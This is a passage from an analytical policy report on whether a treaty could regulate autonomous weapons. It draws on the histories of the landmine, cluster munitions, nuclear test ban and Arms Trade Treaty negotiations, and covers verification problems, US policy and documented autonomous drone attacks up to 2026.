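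They faced the same choice as in the seven-state model, between a mild rule for large arsenals and a strict rule for smaller ones. It isn't obvious that they chose well, since the powers outside the 2008 convention still have no treaty rules specific to cluster munitions. Losing the mild rule may have mattered little, though, because a 12-year phase-out would have lasted until about 2025 and permitted the use of many of these weapons for most of the war in Ukraine.

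The CCW has not adopted a protocol since 2003.

### How coalitions wrote the mine and cluster munitions bans

At a conference in Ottawa in October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, started the Ottawa Process by inviting governments to return within 14 months to sign a ban on antipersonnel mines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) records that 50 states attended the conference as participants and 24 as observers. Delegates met in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels, then negotiated the final text in Oslo in less than three weeks. In December 1997, 122 states signed it. Norway followed the same model for cluster munitions, with five conferences in 15 months.

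The mine and cluster munitions negotiations both allowed a two-thirds vote on matters of substance, but voting mattered less than people often suggest when they describe these processes as a switch from consensus to majority voting. Human Rights Watch reports that the rule in the mine negotiations "was never put to the test", and the 107 states that met in Dublin in 2008 adopted the cluster munitions convention by acclamation.

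The conditions for taking part mattered more than the voting rules. To participate fully in the final negotiations on mines, a state had to sign a declaration committing it to conclude a treaty by the end of 1997. Other states could only observe. The cluster munitions process had a similar requirement. Governments that opposed a ban therefore could not block it from within the negotiations, and the remaining states agreed on enough to settle their differences without voting.

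The United States joined the final talks on the mine treaty in Oslo. It asked for a geographic exception that would have protected its minefields in Korea, and for terms that could have delayed the treaty's entry into force. The other states refused, and the United States did not join the treaty. In a consensus forum, they would have had to give it much of what it wanted or end the talks without a treaty.

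The cluster munitions talks also used a different drafting method from the CCW's. A core group of seven states wrote each draft and incorporated suggestions after every conference. The group avoided the UN habit of putting all the competing options into one text in square brackets, which delegates in Geneva followed in November 2026.

### The nuclear ban treaty

The voting rule was decisive for the nuclear ban treaty. The General Assembly called a conference in December 2016, and delegates finished the text the following July after four weeks of meetings. They adopted it by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands, the only NATO member taking part, voted against it because the text conflicted with its obligations to the alliance. Under consensus, that objection would have been enough to stop the treaty.

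Human Rights Watch attributes the speed partly to the absence of opponents. No nuclear-armed state took part, and the delegations that attended mostly agreed on what they wanted.

So far, none of the nine nuclear-armed states has dismantled a warhead because of the treaty. Human Rights Watch credits it with strengthening norms against nuclear weapons and setting new standards for helping victims of their use and testing, and it may well have done both.

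### Blocked texts that the General Assembly adopted

The Conference on Disarmament negotiated the nuclear test ban for more than two years before India blocked it in 1996. According to Ebo and Prizeman, Australia then established that the text had near-universal support and submitted it to the General Assembly, which adopted it with India voting against. They add that Russia had misgivings about the method but accepted it because of the "exceptional nature of the situation", and that many states insisted that it must not set a precedent.

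In 2013 states did much the same with the Arms Trade Treaty. Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text, and some delegations argued that the text's wide support amounted to consensus anyway. The conference president ruled that it did not. Supporters took the treaty to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

The 1996 nuclear test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty were both drafted under a consensus rule, so the large powers had already shaped the texts before states voted. The votes served only to override a few objectors. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could try this with whatever the expert group has drafted by 2028, but the states they would have to override would probably include the United States and Russia. All five permanent members of the Security Council wanted the test ban, and the United States voted for the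 Arms Trade Treaty.

The Assembly's vote overcame India's veto over the text of the test ban, but it could not bring the treaty into force. That requires ratification by 44 named states, which gives each of them a veto. Nine of the 44 ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed the treaty but not ratified it. India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Mine Ban Treaty needed only 40 ratifications, from any states.

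Nuclear testing has nearly stopped, even though the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force. Governments had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests by 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and from then until the end of 2025 North Korea was the only country with confirmed nuclear test explosions. The major powers had begun their own moratoriums before the treaty, and they had enough data from earlier tests to manage without new ones. That states have largely observed the ban anyway is evidence against the view that binding force matters most.

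There is little evidence that the Arms Trade Treaty has reduced harmful exports. It forbids parties to export weapons that they know would be used in genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, and it requires a risk assessment for other exports. Two of the largest exporters are not parties: the United States signed in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify, and Russia never signed. The treaty has been more useful in national courts. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court relied partly on it when ordering the government to stop exporting parts for F-35 fighter jets to Israel. A political declaration would have given the judges a much weaker legal basis. The Dutch supreme court later returned the decision to the government but told it to reassess the export licence.

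### What the mine and cluster munitions bans changed

The Mine Ban Treaty greatly reduced landmine stockpiles. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) reports that 94 parties have finished destroying their stocks, which totaled more than 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine are the only parties known to have missed their deadlines and kept stocks. The number of countries with mined land has also fallen, and Global Rift counts 32 parties that have cleared all their known minefields.

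Parties to the cluster munitions convention have also kept their promises. DanChurchAid, a Danish aid agency that clears explosives, reports that 42 parties have destroyed their declared stocks. Human Rights Watch reports that by 2022 parties had destroyed nearly 1.5 million munitions containing 178 million smaller explosives. Mines Action Canada, a campaign group, finds no confirmed case of a party using, producing or transferring cluster munitions after joining.

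Many of the states that joined did not need the weapons, but Finland and Poland joined the mine ban late, in 2012, because their armies relied on mines. Each then destroyed about a million of them, which it would not have done without the treaty.

States outside the Mine Ban Treaty changed their behaviour too. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines New Casualties Show Need Support Treaty Ban* (2024) credits the treaty with a drop in production and "the virtual end to transfers" of antipersonnel mines. More than 50 countries once made these mines. By 2025 ICBL-CMC listed 12 non-parties as producers, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing them. The treaty was not the only cause, because the United States had stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty was adopted. Even so, no state voted against the General Assembly's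 annual resolution in support of the treaty until Russia did in 2023, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2024 Major Findings* (2024).

Restraint has proved easier to reverse among non-parties than among parties. In 2022 the United States adopted a policy against transferring antipersonnel mines for use outside Korea, but in November and December 2024 it announced two transfers to Ukraine. Iran has recently advertised antipersonnel mines for export.

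The convention on cluster munitions influenced non-parties less from the start. DanChurchAid lists confirmed use in 2025 and the first half of 2026 by Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of which has joined. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) reports that Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the United States. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress about a planned delivery of almost 50,000 additional US-made cluster munitions.

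Casualty figures are a poor measure of either treaty. Mines and explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and 84 per cent were civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). But Myanmar and Syria, both outside the mine ban, accounted for half of that total. Syria's figure rose because people were returning to mined land after the war. Armed groups, which cannot join the treaty, laid new mines in at least ten countries that are party to it. Without the ban, armies would have had 55 million more mines available to lay, although many would probably have stayed in storage.

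### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention on 6 March 2025. The ICRC called this unprecedented, because "no state has ever denounced a global humanitarian treaty". Less than two weeks later, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland announced in April that it would leave too. The withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025 for the three Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland.

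All five cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the treaty. The ministers said their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern border. Some in their own armed forces had seen less need for mines. *Landmine Monitor 2025* quotes Latvia's commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, as saying in January 2024 that there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems than landmines" and that mines did little against mechanised forces. His Estonian counterpart, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without leaving the treaty. In 2022 the Finnish armed forces wrote that they did not consider antipersonnel mines critical.

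Early in 2025, European governments began to doubt whether the United States would defend them, though the military case for leaving the treaty probably did not change much in those few months. Leaving was a quick way to show resolve to Russia and to voters, but it has since had practical consequences. According to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026), Poland and Finland now plan to manufacture millions of antipersonnel mines.

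Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Treaty in the same way. If a party is at war when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over. In July 2025 Ukraine instead notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation. A speaker at a press conference of the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2025), said this is unlawful because parties promise not to use mines "under any circumstances" and the treaty forbids reservations. The drafters took the quoted wording from the ban on chemical weapons. Canada and the UN also reject the suspension. The campaign's 2026 monitor found that Ukraine had been using antipersonnel mines, according to ABC News.

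These cases show a limit of binding rules. The mine ban did not restrain the states that felt most threatened, and nobody could enforce it against them. Other parties were reluctant to press Ukraine while it was under invasion, and ICBL-CMC called the public reaction to its suspension and to the departures "relatively muted".

Because the treaty was legally binding, the five countries needed parliamentary approval to leave, had to give formal notice, and remained bound for another six months. The most lasting constraint was the lack of mines. Finland had kept only some 12,000 for training, so it left without a usable stockpile and has to start production again. Had these governments only made a political declaration, they could have kept their mines in storage and returned to using them within days.

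Despite the departures, most parties have so far stayed in the Mine Ban Treaty, and others have joined. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, and Lebanon joined in 2026 "in the midst of a crisis", according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). The treaty now has 162 parties, four fewer than just before the first departures took effect. No other state has followed Lithuania out of the cluster munitions convention. The Mine Ban Treaty is weak specifically at retaining countries that border a hostile military power with no such obligations.

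The record gives little support for preferring consensus on the grounds that it could also bind a hostile power. Russia is a party to the CCW's mines protocol but mined Ukraine anyway, and in 2023 it withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty, which it had helped to negotiate. No state has left the laser protocol, but no state has yet had a strong reason to want a blinding laser.

### What carries over to autonomous weapons

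The Mine Ban Treaty already outlaws one kind of autonomous weapon. It defines an antipersonnel mine as one that explodes because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The ban doesn't cover mines designed to be set off by vehicles, or mines that a soldier watches and detonates by remote control. States therefore have nearly thirty years of experience with a rule that depends on what triggers a weapon and whether a human decides to fire it. The proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people would extend this rule to more sophisticated machines.

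In the cluster munitions convention, by contrast, negotiators treated automatic target detection as a way to protect civilians from indiscriminate weapons. The convention exempts munitions that contain fewer than ten explosives, as long as each explosive weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. An artillery shell that releases two sensor-guided charges to search for tanks meets this description, and it is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. The United States now similarly argues that autonomous functions can help protect civilians.

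Some of the methods would transfer easily to autonomous weapons because they don't depend on the type of weapon. Supporters could require governments to endorse the goal of a treaty before they negotiate, let a small group write the drafts, and set a deadline.

Proving harm is a bigger obstacle. By the time of the Ottawa Process, doctors and aid workers had spent years treating people who had stepped on mines in Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan. Survivors attended the negotiations, and everyone knew which weapon had injured them. An autonomous drone causes the same wounds as a piloted one, and investigators may never learn whether an operator approved the strike. Campaigners will find it difficult to build a comparable record even if autonomous weapons kill many civilians.

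Mines and cluster munitions are also identifiable objects, so officials could count them, blow them up in front of witnesses and report the total. Autonomy may be only a software setting on a drone that is otherwise legal, which makes compliance hard to check. A country that left a treaty on autonomous weapons might need only a software update to use them again, whereas Finland needs factories before it can lay mines again in large numbers.

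The ban on blinding lasers shows that states can act without a record of harm, but those lasers had little military value. Autonomous weapons have great military value because they can react faster than a crew and keep working when an enemy jams the link to their operator. Kalniņš could say that armies have better options than mines, but few commanders would now say the same of autonomous drones. If the leading military powers see the whole category as essential, a comprehensive ban may end up like the nuclear ban treaty, which has many parties but has not affected the arsenals that prompted it.

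Those powers would give up much less under parts of the two-tier proposal. The closest equivalent to the laser ban is probably the ICRC's proposed prohibition on weapons whose effects their users cannot predict, since no competent commander wants one. If consensus can still produce a ban, this should be one of the easiest to agree on, yet the expert group left it out of its September 2026 text.

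## Whether a ban without the leading military powers would restrain autonomous weapons

A strict treaty on autonomous weapons would probably start without the United States, Russia and Israel. The case for adopting one anyway has four premises:

- The states that join would comply.
- States outside the treaty would change their behaviour too.
- The ban would cover the weapons that matter on the battlefield.
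- Other states could detect a breach.

The treaty could work even if the last premise is false, since the mine ban has no routine inspections and most parties comply with it anyway. It depends much more on the second and third premises. If those are false, the treaty would mainly restrain governments that would never have been the heaviest users of autonomous weapons.

### Whether parties would comply

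Parties have mostly complied with the bans on mines and cluster munitions, and similar governments would probably comply with a ban on autonomous weapons in peacetime. Defence ministries would write the limits into purchasing contracts, manuals and training. Some breaches could be accidental, for example if a party bought drones from a company in a non-party state and they came with an automatic mode it never ordered. If the treaty bans possession, the buyer would have to delete that mode rather than leave it switched off.

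Parties are less certain to comply in wartime. Five countries near Russia left the mine ban, and Ukraine suspended it while fighting. A party whose operators kept losing contact with their drones would face similar pressure, and its engineers might have the forbidden software ready within days. Parties that are likely to fight a well-equipped enemy are therefore the most likely to break the treaty or leave it.

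### One drone with four software settings

Consider a small quadcopter with a camera, an explosive charge and a cheap processor. Its software decides which legal category it belongs to.

| Setting | What the operator does | What the software does | Autonomous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Flies the drone into a truck | Keeps it stable | No |
| Lock-on | Picks the truck on a screen | Follows and hits it, even if the link fails | No |
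| Confirmed | Approves or rejects each target | Searches an area and proposes targets | No |
| Unconfirmed | Sends the drone to an area | Searches, selects and strikes | Yes |

A programmer can turn the third setting into the fourth by deleting the confirmation step, or by having the drone attack if no answer arrives within five seconds. The airframe, camera, processor and recognition software stay the same. Changing the target profile from military trucks to human beings would also move the drone from the category the ICRC proposes to regulate to the one it proposes to ban.

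The expert group's description would cover a drone with a dormant automatic mode, but not the same drone before that mode is installed, even if installation takes ten minutes. Drafters could extend the ban to any drone that an army can easily convert, but that would include nearly every drone with a camera and a processor, even those that farmers and film crews fly.

The Chemical Weapons Convention handles a similar problem by defining weapons according to purpose, so chlorine is legal for treating water but illegal as a weapon. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise regulate how armed forces configure and use a drone, rather than the hardware. However, the chemical treaty also has inspectors who visit factories and check quantities of chemicals, and inspectors would have nothing comparable to measure in software.

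The software that selects a drone's target may not be on the drone. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should include command software that assigns targets to many drones at once. Each drone might only obey an order, but no person would have chosen the target. A 2025 draft from the expert group described a combination of weapons and other components, which could plausibly include such software. Governments have not settled the definition at home either. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points to a lack of agreement on what the term means just as the Pentagon is adding AI to its weapons.

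Even a well-drafted definition of autonomous weapons would leave out those set to require an operator's confirmation, and the operator might approve a target every few seconds without really examining it. A ban could encourage armies to keep a nominal human in that role. Confirmation would still make a named person responsible for each strike, but it might save few lives. The third premise therefore holds only if the treaty also regulates how much time and information an operator must have.

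### How anyone could detect a breach

An inspector would see the same hardware on the quadcopter under all four settings. Reading the installed code would help, but a state could load different code after the inspection. Most militaries would also refuse to show their code, because an enemy could use it to learn how a drone recognises tanks and how to disguise them.

In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check whether a human had ordered a strike. The state would record the video, the operator's command and the time of each strike. It would keep the file secret but deposit a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, with a treaty organisation. If another state later alleged an autonomous attack, the accused state would open its file and the organisation would compute the hash again. Any alteration since the deposit would produce a different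 code.

The method shows that nobody has changed a record, but not that the record was originally accurate. A state could also leave its autonomous strikes out of the system. The method works best for a government that wants to prove its innocence.

More recent verification proposals deal mainly with larger AI systems. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of verification for agreements on large-scale AI development, using security features in AI chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and staff-based methods such as whistleblower programmes. These methods suit data centres with thousands of expensive chips, but a drone can recognise targets with one cheap processor, and a small team can train its software on ordinary computers. Whistleblower programmes would transfer best to autonomous weapons, because a programmer who removes the step requiring human confirmation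 would understand its purpose.

American officials were working on another kind of verification in 2026, which checks that a system performs as its builders intended. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order President Trump signed on 5 June, gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying military AI. CSIS also recommends tools that trace how a model reached a decision. International inspectors could use such test results if governments shared them, but the order does not require them to.

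Battlefield evidence may be more useful than inspections. Investigators could find an automatic mode in a captured drone's software, though this would not prove that anyone had used it. A series of accurate hits under heavy jamming would be suspicious, but drones using the lock-on setting or controlled through a fibre-optic cable could produce the same pattern. Outsiders are therefore more likely to discover that an army has the forbidden software than to prove that it used it in a particular attack. This is a good reason to ban possession of the automatic mode as well as its use.

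Poor detection matters most when a state has a strong motive to cheat. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and secretly ran a huge weapons programme. A party to an autonomous weapons ban would find it hard to stay in the treaty if it expected its rival to develop autonomous drones in secret.

### How the treaty could affect states outside it

Supporters expect a ban to influence non-parties in several ways, most of which worked to some extent for mines.

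A treaty can stigmatize a weapon, so that leaders avoid using it for fear of political damage. Governments already treat a lack of human oversight as discreditable. In its order, for example, the White House accuses America's competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for such oversight. But because outsiders can rarely tell who or what selected a target, an accused government could claim that an operator had approved the attack. Stigma would probably grow only after a disaster that nobody could explain away, such as a group of drones attacking a crowd after their operators had lost contact with them.

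The United States depends on other countries for bases and airspace. Senator Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that an accident with an autonomous weapon could lead host countries to restrict access to both, and that an enemy might cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. He asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. A treaty could legally require host countries that join it to refuse these weapons, which is now their choice.

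Allies also describe the required human role differently. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, compares the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" with "meaningful human control" in British doctrine. A treaty could give allied planners one standard to demand in joint operations.

Software makes such demands easy to satisfy. An American unit could switch its drones to the confirmed setting while working with Belgians and switch them back afterwards. Allies might therefore secure restraint on their own territory and in joint operations without changing what the United States does alone. These allies would have almost no influence over Russia, whose partners Belarus and North Korea also voted against negotiations.

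Parties to a ban can forbid banks to invest in companies that make the banned weapon, as Belgium did for cluster munitions in 2007. This works if the company has a recognisable product that it can stop making, but autonomous drones use cameras, batteries and processors whose makers sell mainly to civilian customers. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, ran on a Chinese minicomputer with an Nvidia processor. Russia had obtained these parts despite sanctions much stricter than anything a disarmament treaty would impose on a non-party.

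Software companies can refuse to take part, but governments can retaliate. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes how the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Hegseth had ordered in January that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. The June order went further by requiring agencies to ensure that no company could disable a system on which American forces depend. A treaty that the United States had not joined would give an American company a moral argument in such a dispute, but no legal protection. Company refusals would also matter less for small drones, which have little need for the most advanced models.

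A ban on transfers might restrict Ukraine before it restricted Russia. Ukraine buys drones from European companies, whose governments are more likely to join a treaty than those of Russia's suppliers. Unless the treaty made an exception, those companies could not sell Ukraine drones with an automatic mode that Russia remained free to develop.

A ban under customary law could also bind states that don't join a treaty, but it depends on practice that other states can see. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how its rules apply to specific weapons. If other governments don't know which setting American drones use, they can hardly protest or treat American restraint as evidence of a legal rule.

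The second premise is therefore weak for Russia and partly true for the United States. Pressure from allies looks the most promising of these mechanisms, because a host country can demand assurances before the drones arrive and doesn't have to prove what happened in a particular strike.

### What the United States is doing instead

American policy is based on the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. According to a summary by the department, the directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and that weapons perform reliably in realistic tests. It bans no type of weapon and, according to Lawfare, only determines which systems need an extra senior review before development.

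That review has not been much of an obstacle. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The deputy secretary can also waive most of it in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report each waiver, with reasons, to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, according to the law's text, reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory.

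Trump's June order told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Gallego feared that a rushed revision would weaken existing safeguards, including the ability to stop a weapon and limits on the area where it operates. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing the Pentagon's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

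CSIS reports that the US Defense Autonomous Warfare Group was set up in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the budget request for it for 2027 was about $54 billion. In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. It needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo Hegseth could delegate existing powers if legislation does not arrive. The command's approved mission is to field affordable "unmanned capabilities" in large numbers. Many of these may keep a human operator, so the command's creation does not prove that the United States plans to remove people from targeting decisions, but it does make American support for a blanket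 ban on autonomy even less likely.

### The opponents' case and the replies

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient. It already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, whether a person or a machine chose the target, so in their view a new ban would either repeat the law or forbid lawful attacks. For example, existing law might allow an autonomous drone to attack soldiers in a trench far from any civilian, but the ICRC wants to ban such attacks.

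The ICRC replies that commanders cannot properly apply the existing duties to targets they do not know in advance, and that states interpret those duties differently. A specific rule would also help engineers, who can write software that never selects people but cannot easily turn the word "excessive" into code. If the ICRC's proposed ban goes beyond current law, that is a reason to negotiate a treaty.

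Opponents also expect autonomy to reduce harm to civilians. The White House order refers to precise operations that minimise it, and Russia argued in a 2019 working paper that automation could improve accuracy and avoid errors caused by an operator's physical or mental state. Both claims are plausible, but most of the precision comes from better sensors and guidance, which a drone that needs an operator's confirmation to strike can also have. The relevant comparison is between that drone and an identical one that doesn't need confirmation. Opponents have a better case when the link to the operator fails, because an army that cannot use a precise drone may fire artillery instead.

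Jamming is the strongest military reason to want autonomy. According to CSIS, drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and most become useless if they lose contact with their operator. A typical strike also takes three to six people per drone, a heavy burden on an army short of soldiers. CSIS reports that Ukraine already routinely uses software for navigation and target recognition. CSIS is inconsistent about Russia, stating in one place that nobody has fielded a fully autonomous drone and in another that Russia is doing so.

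An army short of operators could still have a person confirm each target. Flying, navigation and searching take most of the labour, and a treaty along the ICRC's lines would not restrict autonomous navigation. Even at ten seconds per target, one person could check 360 targets in an hour. Jamming is a harder problem because it can cut the link just when the drone needs approval. The lock-on setting solves this if the operator has already picked the target, and fibre-optic cables resist jamming, though they limit range and can snag. Neither lets a drone search for new targets deep in jammed territory. Under the two-tier proposal, Ukraine could still send an autonomous drone there to look for radars away from civilians, but not for soldiers. Losing that option would be the ban's greatest military disadvantage for Ukraine.

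The last objection is that rivals would ignore the rules. The Congressional Research Service (2026) suggests that whether the United States develops autonomous weapons may depend on whether its competitors do. Kmentt replies that weapons beyond human control offer no clear military advantage, and that a state that waits for everyone else accepts weapons it considers unlawful, both for itself and for its enemies. Kmentt adds that clear rules would help commanders and companies, and that insisting on universal agreement guarantees inaction.

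Kmentt's first reply is convincing for weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict. It is less convincing for a reliable drone that hunts soldiers after losing its link, because that drone would give its user an obvious advantage. A ban on useless weapons would be easy to accept but would change little, while a ban on useful ones would put a party at a disadvantage if its enemy stayed out. The form of the treaty could reduce this disadvantage. A CCW protocol would by default apply only between its parties, so if Russia stayed out, Poland could join and still prepare to use the weapons against it. However, Poland would then have to keep the forbidden software, which would make it harder to ban possession and easier for other states to doubt Poland's intentions.

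### A strict treaty, a weaker text or no text

SIPRI concludes that any agreement would have limited effect without the large military powers. This is a reason to compare a strict treaty with the realistic alternatives, since no strict treaty that includes those powers is currently available.

The treaty would probably restrain its parties in peacetime, and it might limit how the United States uses autonomous weapons from allied territory. It would do little to restrain Russia in Ukraine. The case for the treaty would be stronger if host countries began to require human confirmation as a condition of American deployments, or if manufacturers outside the treaty removed automatic modes from their export models so they could keep selling to its parties. It would also be stronger if a party facing a hostile neighbour stayed in the treaty during a crisis. If the first parties to come under threat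 left, the treaty would mostly cover states that had no need for the weapons.

A weaker text might achieve more than a ban without the main powers if it changed what those powers do. As in the seven-state model, concessions are worthwhile only if a reluctant power accepts a real limit in return. But even voluntary texts do not always win every power's support. The United States launched a political declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, but Russia and China did not endorse it. About 60 countries supported the non-binding "blueprint" from a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, but China declined to endorse it.

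The simplest way to judge whether a proposed text would restrain the United States is to compare it with Directive 3000.09. If the text requires only appropriate human judgement and realistic testing, American forces could accept it without changing anything. It might still make it harder to weaken the directive, which Trump was able to reopen with a single order. A duty to publish weapons reviews, or a ban on automatic attacks on people in towns, would be better evidence that the concessions had achieved something. Russia has no comparable public directive, so evidence of restraint would have to come from changed military orders and from the software in captured drones.

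Without an agreement, states would still have existing humanitarian law and their own policies. Having no agreement would be the best outcome only if a weak one did harm, for example if governments cited it as proof that everything it did not mention was legal, or used it to end discussion. Supporters of the cluster munitions ban feared something similar when they rejected a weaker protocol in 2011. States can reduce this risk by including a clause that preserves stricter obligations and by setting a date to review the text.

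On present evidence, a weak text that leaves room for stricter rules is probably better than nothing, though perhaps not by much. A strict treaty would be better still if its parties included enough of the countries that host American forces or make drones for export. The number of parties would matter less than whether Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey were among them.

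## Whether failure to regulate autonomous weapons makes unregulated new weapons normal

In Scientific American's *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence*, a journalist wrote in 2024 of the threat of "Terminator-esque war becoming normal". ABC News reports that Pope Leo XIV and many advocacy groups want rules before AI weapons become too common to regulate easily. A broader warning about the Geneva talks is that if states leave autonomous weapons without rules, they will get used to leaving other new weapons without rules too.

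### Three meanings of "normal"

A weapon can be normal because armies commonly use it, because governments and the public accept it, or because the law permits it. A ship's automatic missile defence is normal in all three senses, but other weapons are often normal in only one or two. Ukraine uses antipersonnel mines although it belongs to the treaty that bans them. Lasers that dazzle people temporarily are legal, yet the Philippines accused a Chinese ship of using one and protested.

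The broad warning depends on three claims: that without specific rules more armies will use autonomous weapons, that this use will come to count as acceptable if nobody protests, and that governments will then extend the same tolerance to the next new weapon. If the last claim is false, failure in Geneva could still make autonomous weapons normal, but it would not affect how states treat other new weapons.

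### Documented use up to late 2026

Weapons that find their own targets have existed for decades. *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons* (Fleming, 2025) cites the Mark 24 "Fido", an American torpedo that homed in on the sound of submarines and was in use against German U-boats by 1943. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (Bode and Huelss, 2022) lists air defences, tank protection systems, loitering munitions and armed sentry guns already operating with autonomous functions. According to *As AI evolves, pressure mounts to regulate ‘killer robots’* (Lennon), no autonomous weapons were in use in conflicts when the UN talks began in 2014. That is true only under a much narrower definition than the ICRC's, which includes mines.

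The recent reports concern attacks on land, often by drones that a person can also control, so the question in each case is whether the software chose the target.

| Place and date | Weapon | Source of the claim | Evidence that software chose the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2016 | Israeli-made Harop | Media reports | Weak |
| Libya, 2020 | Turkish-made Kargu-2 | UN expert panel | Weak |
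| Ukraine, 2024 | Ten Ukrainian quadcopters | A drone maker | Moderate |
| Ukraine, July 2026 | Russian winged drone | Ukrainian examination of the wreckage | Fairly strong |
| Sudan, undated | Iranian-made drones | Machine-written database entry | None |
| Gaza and Iran | Targeting software | Press and military commentary | Not applicable, since the software advises people |

*Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) cites media reports that Azerbaijan used a Harop in a deadly attack on a bus in April 2016. The Harop can search for and strike targets by itself, but the reports do not establish that it did so in this attack.

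The Libyan case is better known, but the evidence for it is hardly stronger. *Lethal, autonomous weapons use in Ukraine* quotes the UN panel's statement that drones "or lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating convoys. The "or" leaves unclear which kind of weapon attacked the convoys. Even if it was the Kargu-2, an operator may have picked the targets.

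The account of the 2024 attack in Ukraine is more specific. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that, as drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist, Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front line in an autonomous mode, and piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Kokhanovskyy had a commercial reason to advertise the technology, but a manufacturer gains little by inventing a breach of its own government's policy, and Ukraine's stated policy prohibits using AI in the final stage of interception (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

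The best-documented case occurred in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station, hit a wall and killed three civilians. The New York Times reported in August that Ukrainian investigators believed software had chosen the final target. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that the investigators found no antenna in the wreckage, only a consumer-grade Nvidia minicomputer, and concluded that the drone's software was trained to recognise propane tanks. *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026) adds that they had also examined wrecks from several other attacks. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

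This evidence comes from one side in a war, but much of it is physical. The drone had no antenna, so no operator could have approved the final choice by radio. It may not meet every definition of an autonomous weapon, though. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had directed it towards a specific location. Under the clarification that the chair of the Geneva talks gave in September, Russia could argue that its planners chose the target when they chose the petrol station. The drone fits the ICRC's definition more easily, because its software was searching for anything that resembled a propane tank. The three people died because the drone missed, not because the software selected people as targets.

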